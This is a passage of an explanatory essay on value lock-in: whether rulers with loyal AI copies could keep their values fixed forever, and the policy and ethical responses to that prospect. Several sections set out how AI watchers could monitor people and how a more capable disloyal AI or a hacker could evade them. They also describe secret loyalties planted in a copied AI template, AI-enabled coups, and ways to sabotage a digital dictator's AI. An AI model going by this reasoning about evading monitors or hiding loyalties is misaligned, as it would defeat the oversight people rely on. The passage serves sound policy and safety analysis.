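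Ending ageing would therefore help an established ruler much more than a typical one. Caplan's 80 percent still looks high, because even a 1 percent yearly risk from all other causes would leave an ageless Stalin with a 52 percent chance of lasting another 65 years.

Sandberg's average could also include a few extreme cases. If one ageless dictator in 250 ruled for an extra thousand years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. One such ruler would be enough for lock-in, and records that cover only a few generations can't show whether any would exist.

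Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers medical advances as one possible explanation. If they are the cause, a small part of the effect that Sandberg modelled may already be happening.

Stalin would probably have gained little from immortality alone, since his associates could still have deposed him. He would also have had to replace them with loyal copies. Choosing a human heir doesn't solve the problem either, and most dictators avoid naming one because the heir could gather supporters and remove them early. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed Kazakhstan's presidency to a chosen successor in 2019, after 29 years in office, but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested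 some of his allies. An heir copied from the ruler might be just as ambitious, but would at least want the same policies.

### How values change inside a regime that survives

A dictator's death usually leaves his regime in place. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 (*What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Good Authority).

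| How the leader left | Regime intact a year later | Regime intact five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death in office | 87% | 76% |
| Any other way, such as a coup, revolt or term limit | 43% | 32% |

One explanation for why a regime survives its dictator's death in office is that he leaves behind officials who chose to support him and want to keep their privileges. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution, but it went smoothly to the prime minister.

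The comparison probably exaggerates how harmless a leader's death is to a regime. Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for other autocrats, so many of their regimes were already unusually secure. A revolt often removes the leader and the regime together. Deaths were also more dangerous to regimes that depended on one man. About 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of those with strong institutions.

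Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found that leaders' deaths do change economic growth, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Leaders also seemed to affect policy. They studied deaths because people often remove a leader when the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell whether the new leader caused a recovery. The timing of a heart attack has much less to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, of whom 65 had died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents.

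These results are compatible because they measure different things. Sandberg estimated how long one person stays in power, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor asked whether the same group still governed by the same rules, and Jones and Olken measured growth. Caplan looks at how the state treats its people. After Stalin died, the Communist Party kept power for another 38 years, so the regime passed the five-year test, but it killed far fewer people than it had under him. That change in treatment matters most for value lock-in, and we can learn very little about it from a survival rate of 87 percent.

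Kendall-Taylor and Frantz have some evidence that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-ruling autocrat leaves, even though democracy follows in only 24 percent of cases. They warn that the easing may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule. A government that arrests fewer people after its leader dies may feel less threatened, and might increase arrests again in the next crisis.

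In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan suggests that a regime's values might change as its officials are replaced. He argues that revolutions put fanatics in charge, but a stable regime attracts careerists who dislike risk and are a little squeamish. After two generations, careerists far outnumber true believers. Few officials would then kill for the party's doctrine, though the party keeps its name and may still recite that doctrine.

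This process doesn't always lead to reform. On a War on the Rocks podcast, the political scientist Joseph Torigian argues that Khrushchev and Deng won power through intrigue and promises to the military and security services. Their reforms may have depended a lot on which plotter happened to win. China has since partly reversed its reforms. According to Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), Pei now considers the country closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarianism. The same party has governed China throughout, with very different policies under different leaders.

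Organisations other than states have also outlived their original aims. The Knights Hospitaller began by caring for sick pilgrims in Jerusalem in the eleventh century, became a military order that ruled Rhodes and later Malta, and survive today as a Catholic order that runs medical charities. Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio, and it turned to birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated polio in the United States.

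Loyal copies might have prevented the first of these changes, since a monk who had founded a hospital might well have objected when his successors bought warships. They probably wouldn't have prevented the second, because Roosevelt would probably have seen no point in running a polio charity once polio was gone. A government of copies would block changes that come from recruiting new people with different aims, which seems to have been the main way values changed in the Soviet Union and China. But it would still make any change that the principal himself would have made in the circumstances.

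### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who survives his rivals still needs people to carry out his orders. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that in regimes whose long-serving leaders died in office, officials and soldiers broadly agreed on using repression. Uzbekistan's security forces violently suppressed protests at Andijan in 2005, and Guinea's killed at least 30 protesters in 2007. Both countries' presidents stayed in power until they died. But in Burkina Faso, several of President Blaise Compaoré's allies deserted him from 2010 onwards, and protests in the police and army grew into a mutiny in 2011. He resigned during mass protests in 2014.

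*AGI and Lock-in* divides rebellions into two kinds: those that succeed because the ruler's supporters join in or stand aside, and those that could succeed even if all his supporters fought back. Loyal copies would prevent only the first kind. Whether a rebellion of the second kind could succeed depends on how much stronger the regime is than its subjects.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about how a small group might seize power, including in a democracy. One of the three main risks it identifies is that the head of a government, army or AI company could make an AI workforce loyal to him alone. A summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants. A president who ordered human troops to fire on a crowd would have to worry that they might refuse, but machines loyal only to him would obey.

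Another of their risks is a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, which could threaten the principal as much as anyone. Suppose a plotter needs 20 human officers to depose Stalin, and each one he approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. He has only a 12 percent chance of recruiting all 20 without being reported. If every officer is a copy of one template, he needs only to alter the template before the regime copies it, which an engineer could do alone.

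The regime could examine one template far more thoroughly than any army could vet a million recruits, so Stalin might still be better off with an army of copies. But he would have replaced many small risks of betrayal with a single risk of losing the whole army at once. He could reduce that risk by using several templates from separate teams and having each group of copies watch the others, though he would then have to keep more than one design loyal.

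Refusal also gives a ruler information. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think long-serving personalist leaders are prone to mistakes because they surround themselves with yes-men and lose touch with the public. Copies who shared Stalin's goals would have less reason to flatter him. A copy serving as a minister would want the harvest plan to succeed, so he would want Stalin to know if it was failing. But if the failure came from one of Stalin's own blind spots, the copy might miss it too, and a human official who would have resigned in protest would be gone.

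### A population designed to approve

Past totalitarian rulers tried to change their subjects by force. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

A future dictator might design such servants, as MacAskill expects. A society could drift into this without a dictator if everyone who made an AI or had a child chose already popular moral views for it. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing each new generation to agree with the last could stop it.

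Stalin could outnumber the people already alive with designed minds, but he would still have to deal with a few billion humans with their own opinions for decades, or much longer if medicine ended ageing. He would also need to solve the alignment problem for a whole population of designed minds. Existing language-model agents can behave very differently after reading one another's work, so he should not be confident that minds which approved of him when he made them would always do so.

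He would face the same choice with his subjects as with his ministers. Subjects who admired whatever he currently wanted would not keep his values from changing, while subjects designed to love collective farms might turn against him if he broke the farms up.

Designed approval would also make mistakes harder to detect. Farmers who loved the farms could still report a bad harvest, but they might be the least likely to blame the farms for it.

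### New technology and new ideas

A regime's values might stop suiting the world even if all its subjects were loyal. Garfinkel gives the example of farming, which changed how people lived and then what they valued. Finnveden and colleagues add that technology can change which ideas spread, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism grow.

They expect a dominant institution to face much less pressure to adopt whatever values a new technology favours. If it already controls most of the world's armies and factories, a small group whose values better suit a new invention could use that advantage to overtake it only if the invention were extraordinarily powerful.

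Loyal AI might reduce the pressure even without dominance, because Finnveden and colleagues expect values to limit what an AI does much less than they limit what humans do. A human communist might run a stock exchange badly because he hates it, but an AI that wanted communism in a thousand years could run one very well for now if the profits would help. This argument works when the principal's goal lies far in the future, but not when the goal concerns how people should live today. If Stalin wants a planned economy for its own sake, his copies can't switch to markets whenever markets work better, and he has to accept any growth he loses as a result.

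The pressure from new machines would end at technological maturity, MacAskill's term for the point at which invention runs out. He also thinks a very advanced government would forecast well enough to avoid most accidental losses of power. But the regime would first have to survive the intelligence explosion, which might be the hardest period in history to govern.

Even after technological maturity, people could still think of new arguments, such as that digital labourers belong to the working class. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime whose officials were truly loyal would have little reason to suppress ideas, since the rest of the population could not overthrow it. But if it had to shield its officials from certain arguments, it might need to stop the public from inventing or spreading them. It might also have to ban better AI if it had chosen its officials for stability rather than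 ability, since a group with more capable AI could become a threat. Both bans would need continual enforcement, which is much easier for a regime with no rivals.

### Why copying does not defeat a rival

Karnofsky thinks technology could remove death, generational change and disorder as causes of upheaval much more easily than it could remove competition between societies. If Stalin can fill his army with loyal copies, an American president can do the same. Suppose Stalin has 40 percent of the world's computers and his rival has 60 percent. If they run equally good soldiers, Stalin is still outnumbered. He may even do worse than with ordinary soldiers, because he insists on copies that share his goals while his rival can use whichever minds fight best.

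Rivals can change a regime without attacking it. Caplan believes Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

On Econlib, Caplan describes this as a dilemma for totalitarian states. A regime needs successors who still believe in it, so it should keep them away from foreign influences. But a country that isolates its future leaders risks falling dangerously behind. Loyal copies ease the dilemma. Stalin could send some copies abroad to study foreign factories, read their reports, and appoint ministers copied from a saved version that had never left home. He would still need officials at home to understand and apply what the travellers had learned, and those officials might learn more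 than he wanted.

A world government would remove the dilemma, which is why Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger. One of his readers suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure. Egypt is only weak support, since its many dynasties included foreign conquerors and no single ruler's aims lasted throughout.

Karnofsky describes several ways rivalry might end. Whoever first builds AI that automates research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy, perhaps with a way to enforce the deal. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

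If none of these happened, competition might continue for a very long time and reward whoever worked hardest and fought most aggressively. Karnofsky thinks the result could be fairly predictable, with such beings filling most of the galaxy, but it would not be the future Stalin chose. Stalin's copies would have to become more like their competitors or lose ground to them, as Shulman warned about emulations.

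A principal therefore has to win, or at least secure a permanent share of power, before he can rely on his copies for anything else. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely stable totalitarianism is, but a highly simplified calculation in its profile puts the chance below 1 percent.

### What it would cost to stay dominant

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from an institution that is already dominant and can make any number of loyal agents. These agents could do every job the institution needed done to survive. A general strike can paralyse a government today, but it would achieve little if loyal AIs ran the power stations, farms and weapons factories. Opponents would instead have to do something actively harmful, which the institution could watch for.

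Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a separate loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, then common in AI, cost about $10 an hour. Together, the eight chips probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, the same year of watching would cost between about $290 and $14,600 ten years later.

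| Price of computing | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 price | $87,600 | $701 trillion |
| 6 times cheaper | $14,600 | $117 trillion |
| 300 times cheaper | $292 | $2.3 trillion |

The world produces somewhat over $110 trillion a year. Constant surveillance would cost about six times world output at the 2022 price and about 2 percent of it at the lowest price. Even with slow progress, a second decade would bring the cost down to about $19 trillion. In 2022 there were only enough chips to run a few million such watchers, but Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to make the world much richer and computers much more plentiful. They think future societies will have far more AI systems than humans, so assigning one to each person would take only a small share of them.

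A regime could probably manage with much less. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to control some ideas and technologies, but most citizens would never be involved in a serious plot. Administration need not be an obstacle either, since China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population.

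Some plots would still escape notice. Suppose a plot needs ten separate steps to succeed, and the regime has a 50 percent chance of noticing each. About one plot in a thousand would go undetected, so if someone tried every year, the regime would fall after about a thousand years on average. If it noticed 87 percent of steps, the average would rise to about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues add that the regime could improve its chances further by learning from every mistake it noticed.

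This calculation treats each step as a separate chance of detection. A hacker who switched off all the watchers at once could carry out all ten steps unseen. Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty here, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised. Watching AI systems is also harder than watching people. If a disloyal AI were much more capable than its watcher, the watcher might see all its actions without understanding their purpose. The regime would need to have the best AI itself or prevent anyone from building a better one.

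### Permanent borders, distant colonies and aliens

A principal who failed to take control of everything might still keep the territory he held. MacAskill calls conditions "defence-dominant" when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually learned to overcome both. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent in space if star systems are very hard to invade. Stalin, for example, could then lock in his values in his own star systems, while his neighbours followed different values in theirs.

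The initial division of space would matter greatly. If each star system went to whoever reached it first, the groups strongest at the start of settlement could keep their advantage indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed scheme could contain a mistake that became permanent.

This could become urgent soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots, which would build factories and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions. A regime that controlled only one country when the race to settle other star systems began might end up with a large share of the galaxy.

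Distance would make that share harder to govern. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime could outlive the Earth by staying in a few nearby star systems, only a few years apart by radio. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a governor on the far side who asked the capital whether digital labourers counted as workers would wait about 200,000 years for an answer.

Every distant colony would therefore need its own saved copy of Stalin and its own court. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would still be possible, because each expedition could take the original values with it. If colonies developed different methods, they could settle their differences when they met by following a procedure fixed before they left. By contrast, Hanson has described an expansion in which colonies vary and the ones that spread fastest come to dominate.

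If defence were much easier than attack, Stalin's capital would be safe from rivals, but it also couldn't reconquer a colony that rebelled after its values changed. The regime would have to prevent value drift before each expedition left, since it might never be able to correct it afterwards. It would have the same problem with dissidents who escaped and founded their own civilisation, unless it had already occupied everywhere they could go.

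Loyal copies also can't guarantee that the regime would be stronger than an alien civilisation. If occupied systems were easy to defend, each side could keep its own. If they weren't, *AGI and Lock-in* makes no firm prediction. In the models it cites, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common, so this risk matters little to a regime that hopes to last a few million years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should isolate each group of neighbouring galaxies, at most a few dozen, from all the others, and a regime that controlled its whole group by then would never meet an outsider again.

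## Whether fixing values would be wrong, and how change could be kept possible

A permanent government run by copies of Stalin would be terrible mainly because of what Stalin wanted. It is harder to say whether a ruler with better values would also do wrong by making them permanent, and whether a society could prevent permanent rule without creating a power able to impose it.

### Permanent mistakes

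Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned hundreds of slaves. Loyal copies that preserved his conduct along with his words might still own slaves today. People living now have probably also made moral mistakes that they haven't noticed. In the introduction to Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill advises us to assume that we have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision of them today.

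Being right about most moral questions might not be enough. Suppose a ruler has a 95 percent chance of being right about each of 20 moral questions. If the chances are independent, he has only a 36 percent chance of being right about all 20. Some of his errors might matter little, but an error about whether, say, farm animals or digital minds count morally could outweigh everything he got right.

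Locking in values could also stop people from finding the errors in them. If moral progress needs newcomers, as Planck thought scientific progress did, a regime of loyal copies would have no newcomers in office, because every new official would be another copy of the same person.

People sometimes change their moral views during their lifetimes. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from about a quarter of adults in 1996 to about 60 percent in 2015, which is too fast for births and deaths alone to explain. Officials who never died could therefore improve their views by listening to others. But a regime determined to preserve its founder's values would treat the improvement as drift from those values and reset the officials.

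### The lock-in paradox

Leaving everything open to change is also risky, because voters could give one ruler permanent power. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", since a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill suggests protecting some forms of free speech and perhaps stopping any one country from becoming too populous, in passages quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Germany's constitution does something similar on a small scale by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

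*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives another reason to want stability. Digital minds might live much faster than humans, so wars and revolutions might come faster too. If a digital society ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one great upheaval every century of its own time, humans would live through one about every five weeks. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need an extremely stable peace and lasting protection from expropriation.

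Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in *AGI and Lock-in*. An institution could resist all change except a few kinds that its members endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection. It might use the same saved states, courts and loyalty tests as Stalin's regime, but its officials' fixed goal would be to carry out the result of each election and make sure the next one took place.

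The founders would still have to decide who could vote. If 100 million people voted and one party made 100 million copies of a loyal supporter, it could win every election. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. They think a law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if each copy mattered as much morally as anyone else. But a rule that excluded every digital mind would also take the vote from a citizen who had uploaded herself. If the founders chose the wrong rule and barred voters from changing it, it could stay in force for as long as elections were held.

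### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both proposed postponing such decisions. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. Suggested lengths for this "long reflection" range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. People would also try out different ways of living, and migration between societies would give some evidence of which were better.

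*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that such a pause could make people worse at thinking. Trade and war punish groups that misunderstand the world, and engineering trains people to reason carefully. If the economy stopped growing, people could get ahead mainly at one another's expense, and moral argument might become propaganda about who deserved more. The essay concludes that people should reflect while the economy grows and they settle space. It acknowledges that MacAskill does not clearly rule out growth. The essay also cites Japan, which shut out the world and made no great advance. That example is weak evidence about a whole world devoted to open debate.

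In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. He thinks a world government that prevented such changes for centuries would have to be much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might come to see a static world as ideal, and a small group might be able to veto any proposal to allow change again. If 200 groups each had a veto and a 5 percent chance of using it, such a proposal would pass about once in 28,500 attempts.

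Ord does not want a single world government. He guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe, and he warns that a politically uniform world could permanently lock in bad values.

Hanson doubts that controls would be safe even if they were more limited. A power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to stop nations from outgrowing one another, could also impose its own values permanently. He says MacAskill's book never discusses this risk from the regulations MacAskill favours. Hanson accepts that free competition might also make values converge in the long run, but expects them to converge much faster if central bodies regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

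A weaker authority would be less dangerous but easier to defy. International inspectors monitored North Korea's main nuclear site until the country expelled them in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. Schliesser would look for institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. A coalition whose members all kept their own armies might do this better than a world government, because no member could easily impose its values on the others. But the coalition might act too slowly against a country whose lead was growing every week.

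### A ruler with good values

Suppose the principal is a kind, thoughtful, widely trusted doctor whose values really are good. If only outcomes matter, she seems to have a reason to make those values permanent, since a later government might be worse. MacAskill notes that a fascist could reason the same way about the danger of liberal democracy. The argument therefore supports making the doctor's values permanent only if she is right and has good grounds for thinking so.

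She might struggle to find such grounds. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. The doctor could ask 10,000 copies of herself, but they would share her blind spots. She would learn more from people who disagreed with her, provided those people were free to argue and her officials were free to act on what they learned. She would then be protecting a way of revising her values more than the values themselves.

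A ruler who tried to fix her own moral view would also give up the benefits of compromise. Bostrom and Shulman consider a choice between giving all resources to humans and giving them all to digital minds that would benefit far more from them. If humans got 0.01 percent and the digital minds got the rest, the result would be about 99.99 percent as good as possible for someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing. Because the future could be so rich, the same division might also be over 90 percent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. The ruler could choose this division as insurance against her own mistakes, but nobody else could force her to.

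In the discussion of *How to make the future better*, a LessWrong post, one participant argues that a dictator would probably not have good moral views and would leave nobody else to trade with. Another worries more that competition could derail philosophical progress. The doctor could protect people who paused to think from rivals who didn't. This would be a real advantage of her rule, but it would last only as long as she wanted them to think freely.

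Another objection would apply even if the doctor were right about everything. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, complains that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority from the people who will live with the results. Drawing on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, he argues that it is very bad to force people to take part in things they find repugnant. If the doctor required genetic enhancement for every child, she would force some parents to act against their consciences, even if enhancement was good for the children.

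Schliesser wants societies to tolerate closed-minded people as well as open-minded ones. This is risky because some of the tolerated groups might lock in their own values given the chance. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, restates MacAskill's more modest point that later generations will probably understand more than we do, so we should not impose our judgments on them. Both arguments allow lasting protections for dissent, which are much easier to defend than permanent obedience to the doctor's opinions.

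### What a ruler would owe the copies

Even a kind ruler would have to keep her officials loyal, and doing so might wrong them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company places her in staged situations, lets her think she has escaped, and erases her memories and adjusts her mind whenever she makes an undesirable choice. One stage of testing lasts about 10 million years for Emma but just under two years for the company.

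Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance and exploitation. A regime of loyal copies might do all of these things as routine administration, by deleting officials, staging fake coups to test them, reading their thoughts and reversing changes in their values.

These acts would wrong the copies only if the copies mattered morally. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that her interests are at least comparable to a human's below 1 percent. Suppose a regime deleted a billion emulated officials a year, and deleting such a mind is as bad as killing a person. Even at 1 percent, the expected toll would equal 10 million human deaths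 a year. In ten years, that would match Caplan's estimate of how many civilians totalitarian governments have killed.

Deleting a copy may not always be very bad. A copy who has existed for an hour might lose only an hour of memories, while one who has served as a minister for 30 years would lose most of what made her a distinct person. The regime could save each copy's final state so that someone could restart it later. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem, because the operator would have to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody destroyed them. Making more copies could also multiply the wrong of creating them. Bostrom and Shulman see more value in saved states, at least for early AI systems that society has had to restrict for its own safety. A later, safer society could use the saved states to compensate those systems.

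The copies might say they consented. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI is able to consent, but they don't think consent is always enough. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed a huge exploited underclass. Shulman's 2010 scheme, in which an operator searches for people who will accept deletion and then copies them by the billion, could produce such an underclass.

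Designed consent is also flawed because Emma can't agree to the process that makes her agreeable, which has to happen first, and the company deceives her too much for any later consent to be informed. An emulation of the principal avoids part of this problem. If the doctor agrees before her scan that the state may delete her copies after a year, each copy will remember agreeing, and nobody will have engineered that decision. But human volunteers can usually withdraw their consent, and a copy who changed her mind on the last day would have a strong claim to the same right.

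Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to create a mind that wants to serve. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI's motives is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. They want AIs that are likely to approve of having been created, but they would still avoid creating a miserable mind, even if it approved. Schwitzgebel, in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, objects even to creating happy servants. He argues that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first, so nobody should design persons who reliably serve human goals. The paper's opening, included in *New Paper in Draft* (2025), gives the example of Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is serenely happy and would gladly die to make a girl's life even modestly better.

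Pruss (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's principle that we must not treat persons merely as means. He argues that whoever designs a digital person's basic purposes takes a kind of control that nobody has a right to. He thinks it is wrong to make a person for any purpose of our own, even the purpose of letting that person live freely. This argument applies more clearly to a designed agent than to an emulation, whose purposes come from the person scanned. But an emulation would probably have a stronger claim to be conscious, so deleting it would be harder to excuse.

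Bradley and Saad think Emma should have the chance to reflect on her values and perhaps change them. A regime that gave this right to the copies serving as its officials could not reset them for using it, and so would lose one of its main protections against drift. Treating the copies well might therefore be incompatible with using them to fix values.

### Laws that expire

To keep change possible, major laws and institutions could lapse after, say, 20 years unless someone reauthorises them, as MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He quotes Jefferson's view that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and copies of Jefferson that were loyal to this view would have to let his laws expire.

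MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were easier to persuade to join because the first agreements were temporary.

For minds that run much faster than humans, MacAskill suggests measuring a law's term by the amount of computing done. If officials ran a thousand times faster than humans, a 20-year law would bind them for 20,000 years of their own experience.

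Expiry can prevent a law from becoming permanent only if there is a real chance that its renewal will fail. If each renewal had a 10 percent chance of failing, a law that came up every 20 years would have about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting a millennium. But if copies of the ruler did the voting, or the regime designed its voters to agree, the chance of failure could shrink towards zero and the law could last forever. Good laws would expire too. A bill of rights that lapsed every 20 years unless renewed would give a would-be dictator a regular opportunity to get rid of it, so MacAskill's proposal suits uncertain questions better than basic protections. He thinks it is particularly compelling for AI rights and the ownership of space.

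### Keeping power divided

Preventing one person from gaining control would avoid many of these problems. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing that they do. AI companies would also need security strong enough to limit even their own executives' access. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want several parts of society to share control of autonomous security forces.

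Suppose a plotter needs to corrupt the AI from all three of an army's suppliers and has a 10 percent chance with each. The chance of success is one in a thousand if the suppliers are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if all three train on the same data and the plotter only has to corrupt that. Governments would therefore have to check where the models came from as well as who sold them.

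Citizens might need powerful AI advisers of their own once the government no longer depended on their labour. People living under an autocracy would need communication tools that its AI couldn't easily censor. These advisers and tools would help opponents organise, but they couldn't stop an army that was already loyal to one man.

Dividing power between countries is harder. MacAskill would like several countries to develop superintelligence together, or democratic allies to gain more influence over the supply of advanced chips. He warns that even a democracy could become autocratic if it dominated the world and no longer needed human workers or soldiers. Some of his proposals would also help democracies stay ahead of autocracies, and he admits that this could fuel an arms race.

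Slowing AI development would give governments more time, but each would fear that a rival might speed up in secret. MacAskill thinks a country with a large lead could slow down without losing it, and other countries might accept its lead in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits. He thinks the leader should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of very large benefits to an 80 percent chance of getting all of them. The other countries would have to trust the leader to keep its promise once it could overpower them. For this reason, MacAskill prefers plans that also spread power within the leading country or among a coalition.

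### Weakening the copies' stability

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, suggests that if a digital dictator took control, it might help to target the error correction that would keep his mind from changing. For example, someone could add random noise to an AI's weights while it ran, making it less consistent and less able to hold on to power.

A saboteur who added noise to the copies would have to reach most of them at once, since the regime could repair a few damaged ones from its archives. The noise would be as likely to make the copies crueller as kinder. Formation Research admits that noise would probably make an AI worse at everything, including work that people rely on. Nobody has shown how to use noise to weaken a dictator's control over people without also harming useful systems such as self-driving cars.

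Restarting the AI seems even less promising against loyal copies. Formation Research hopes that a regular restart would return the AI to an earlier state that no longer fits the world, giving others a chance to take over. But the regime Shulman describes would routinely restart its officials to keep them loyal. It could restart a few at a time, so someone would always be in charge. A restart would help only if it affected nearly all the copies at once and someone was ready to act before they recovered.

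Making the copies easier to correct would help only if the right people could correct them. If only the principal had that power, the copies would follow his current wishes, so his policies could change, but the copies would also keep him in office. If a court or parliament shared the power, it could end his rule, so he would have a strong reason to remove its access.

Formation Research also suggests building AI systems that wear out or stop working after a set time. A ruler who depended on an outside supplier for replacements would need that supplier's continued cooperation. This limit on the systems' lifespan would fail if his copies could rewrite their own design, and the group acknowledges that a superintelligence might defeat some of its proposals. Even if the limit held, the supplier could bring down every government that used its systems by refusing to replace them, which would make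 it the kind of central power that Hanson fears.
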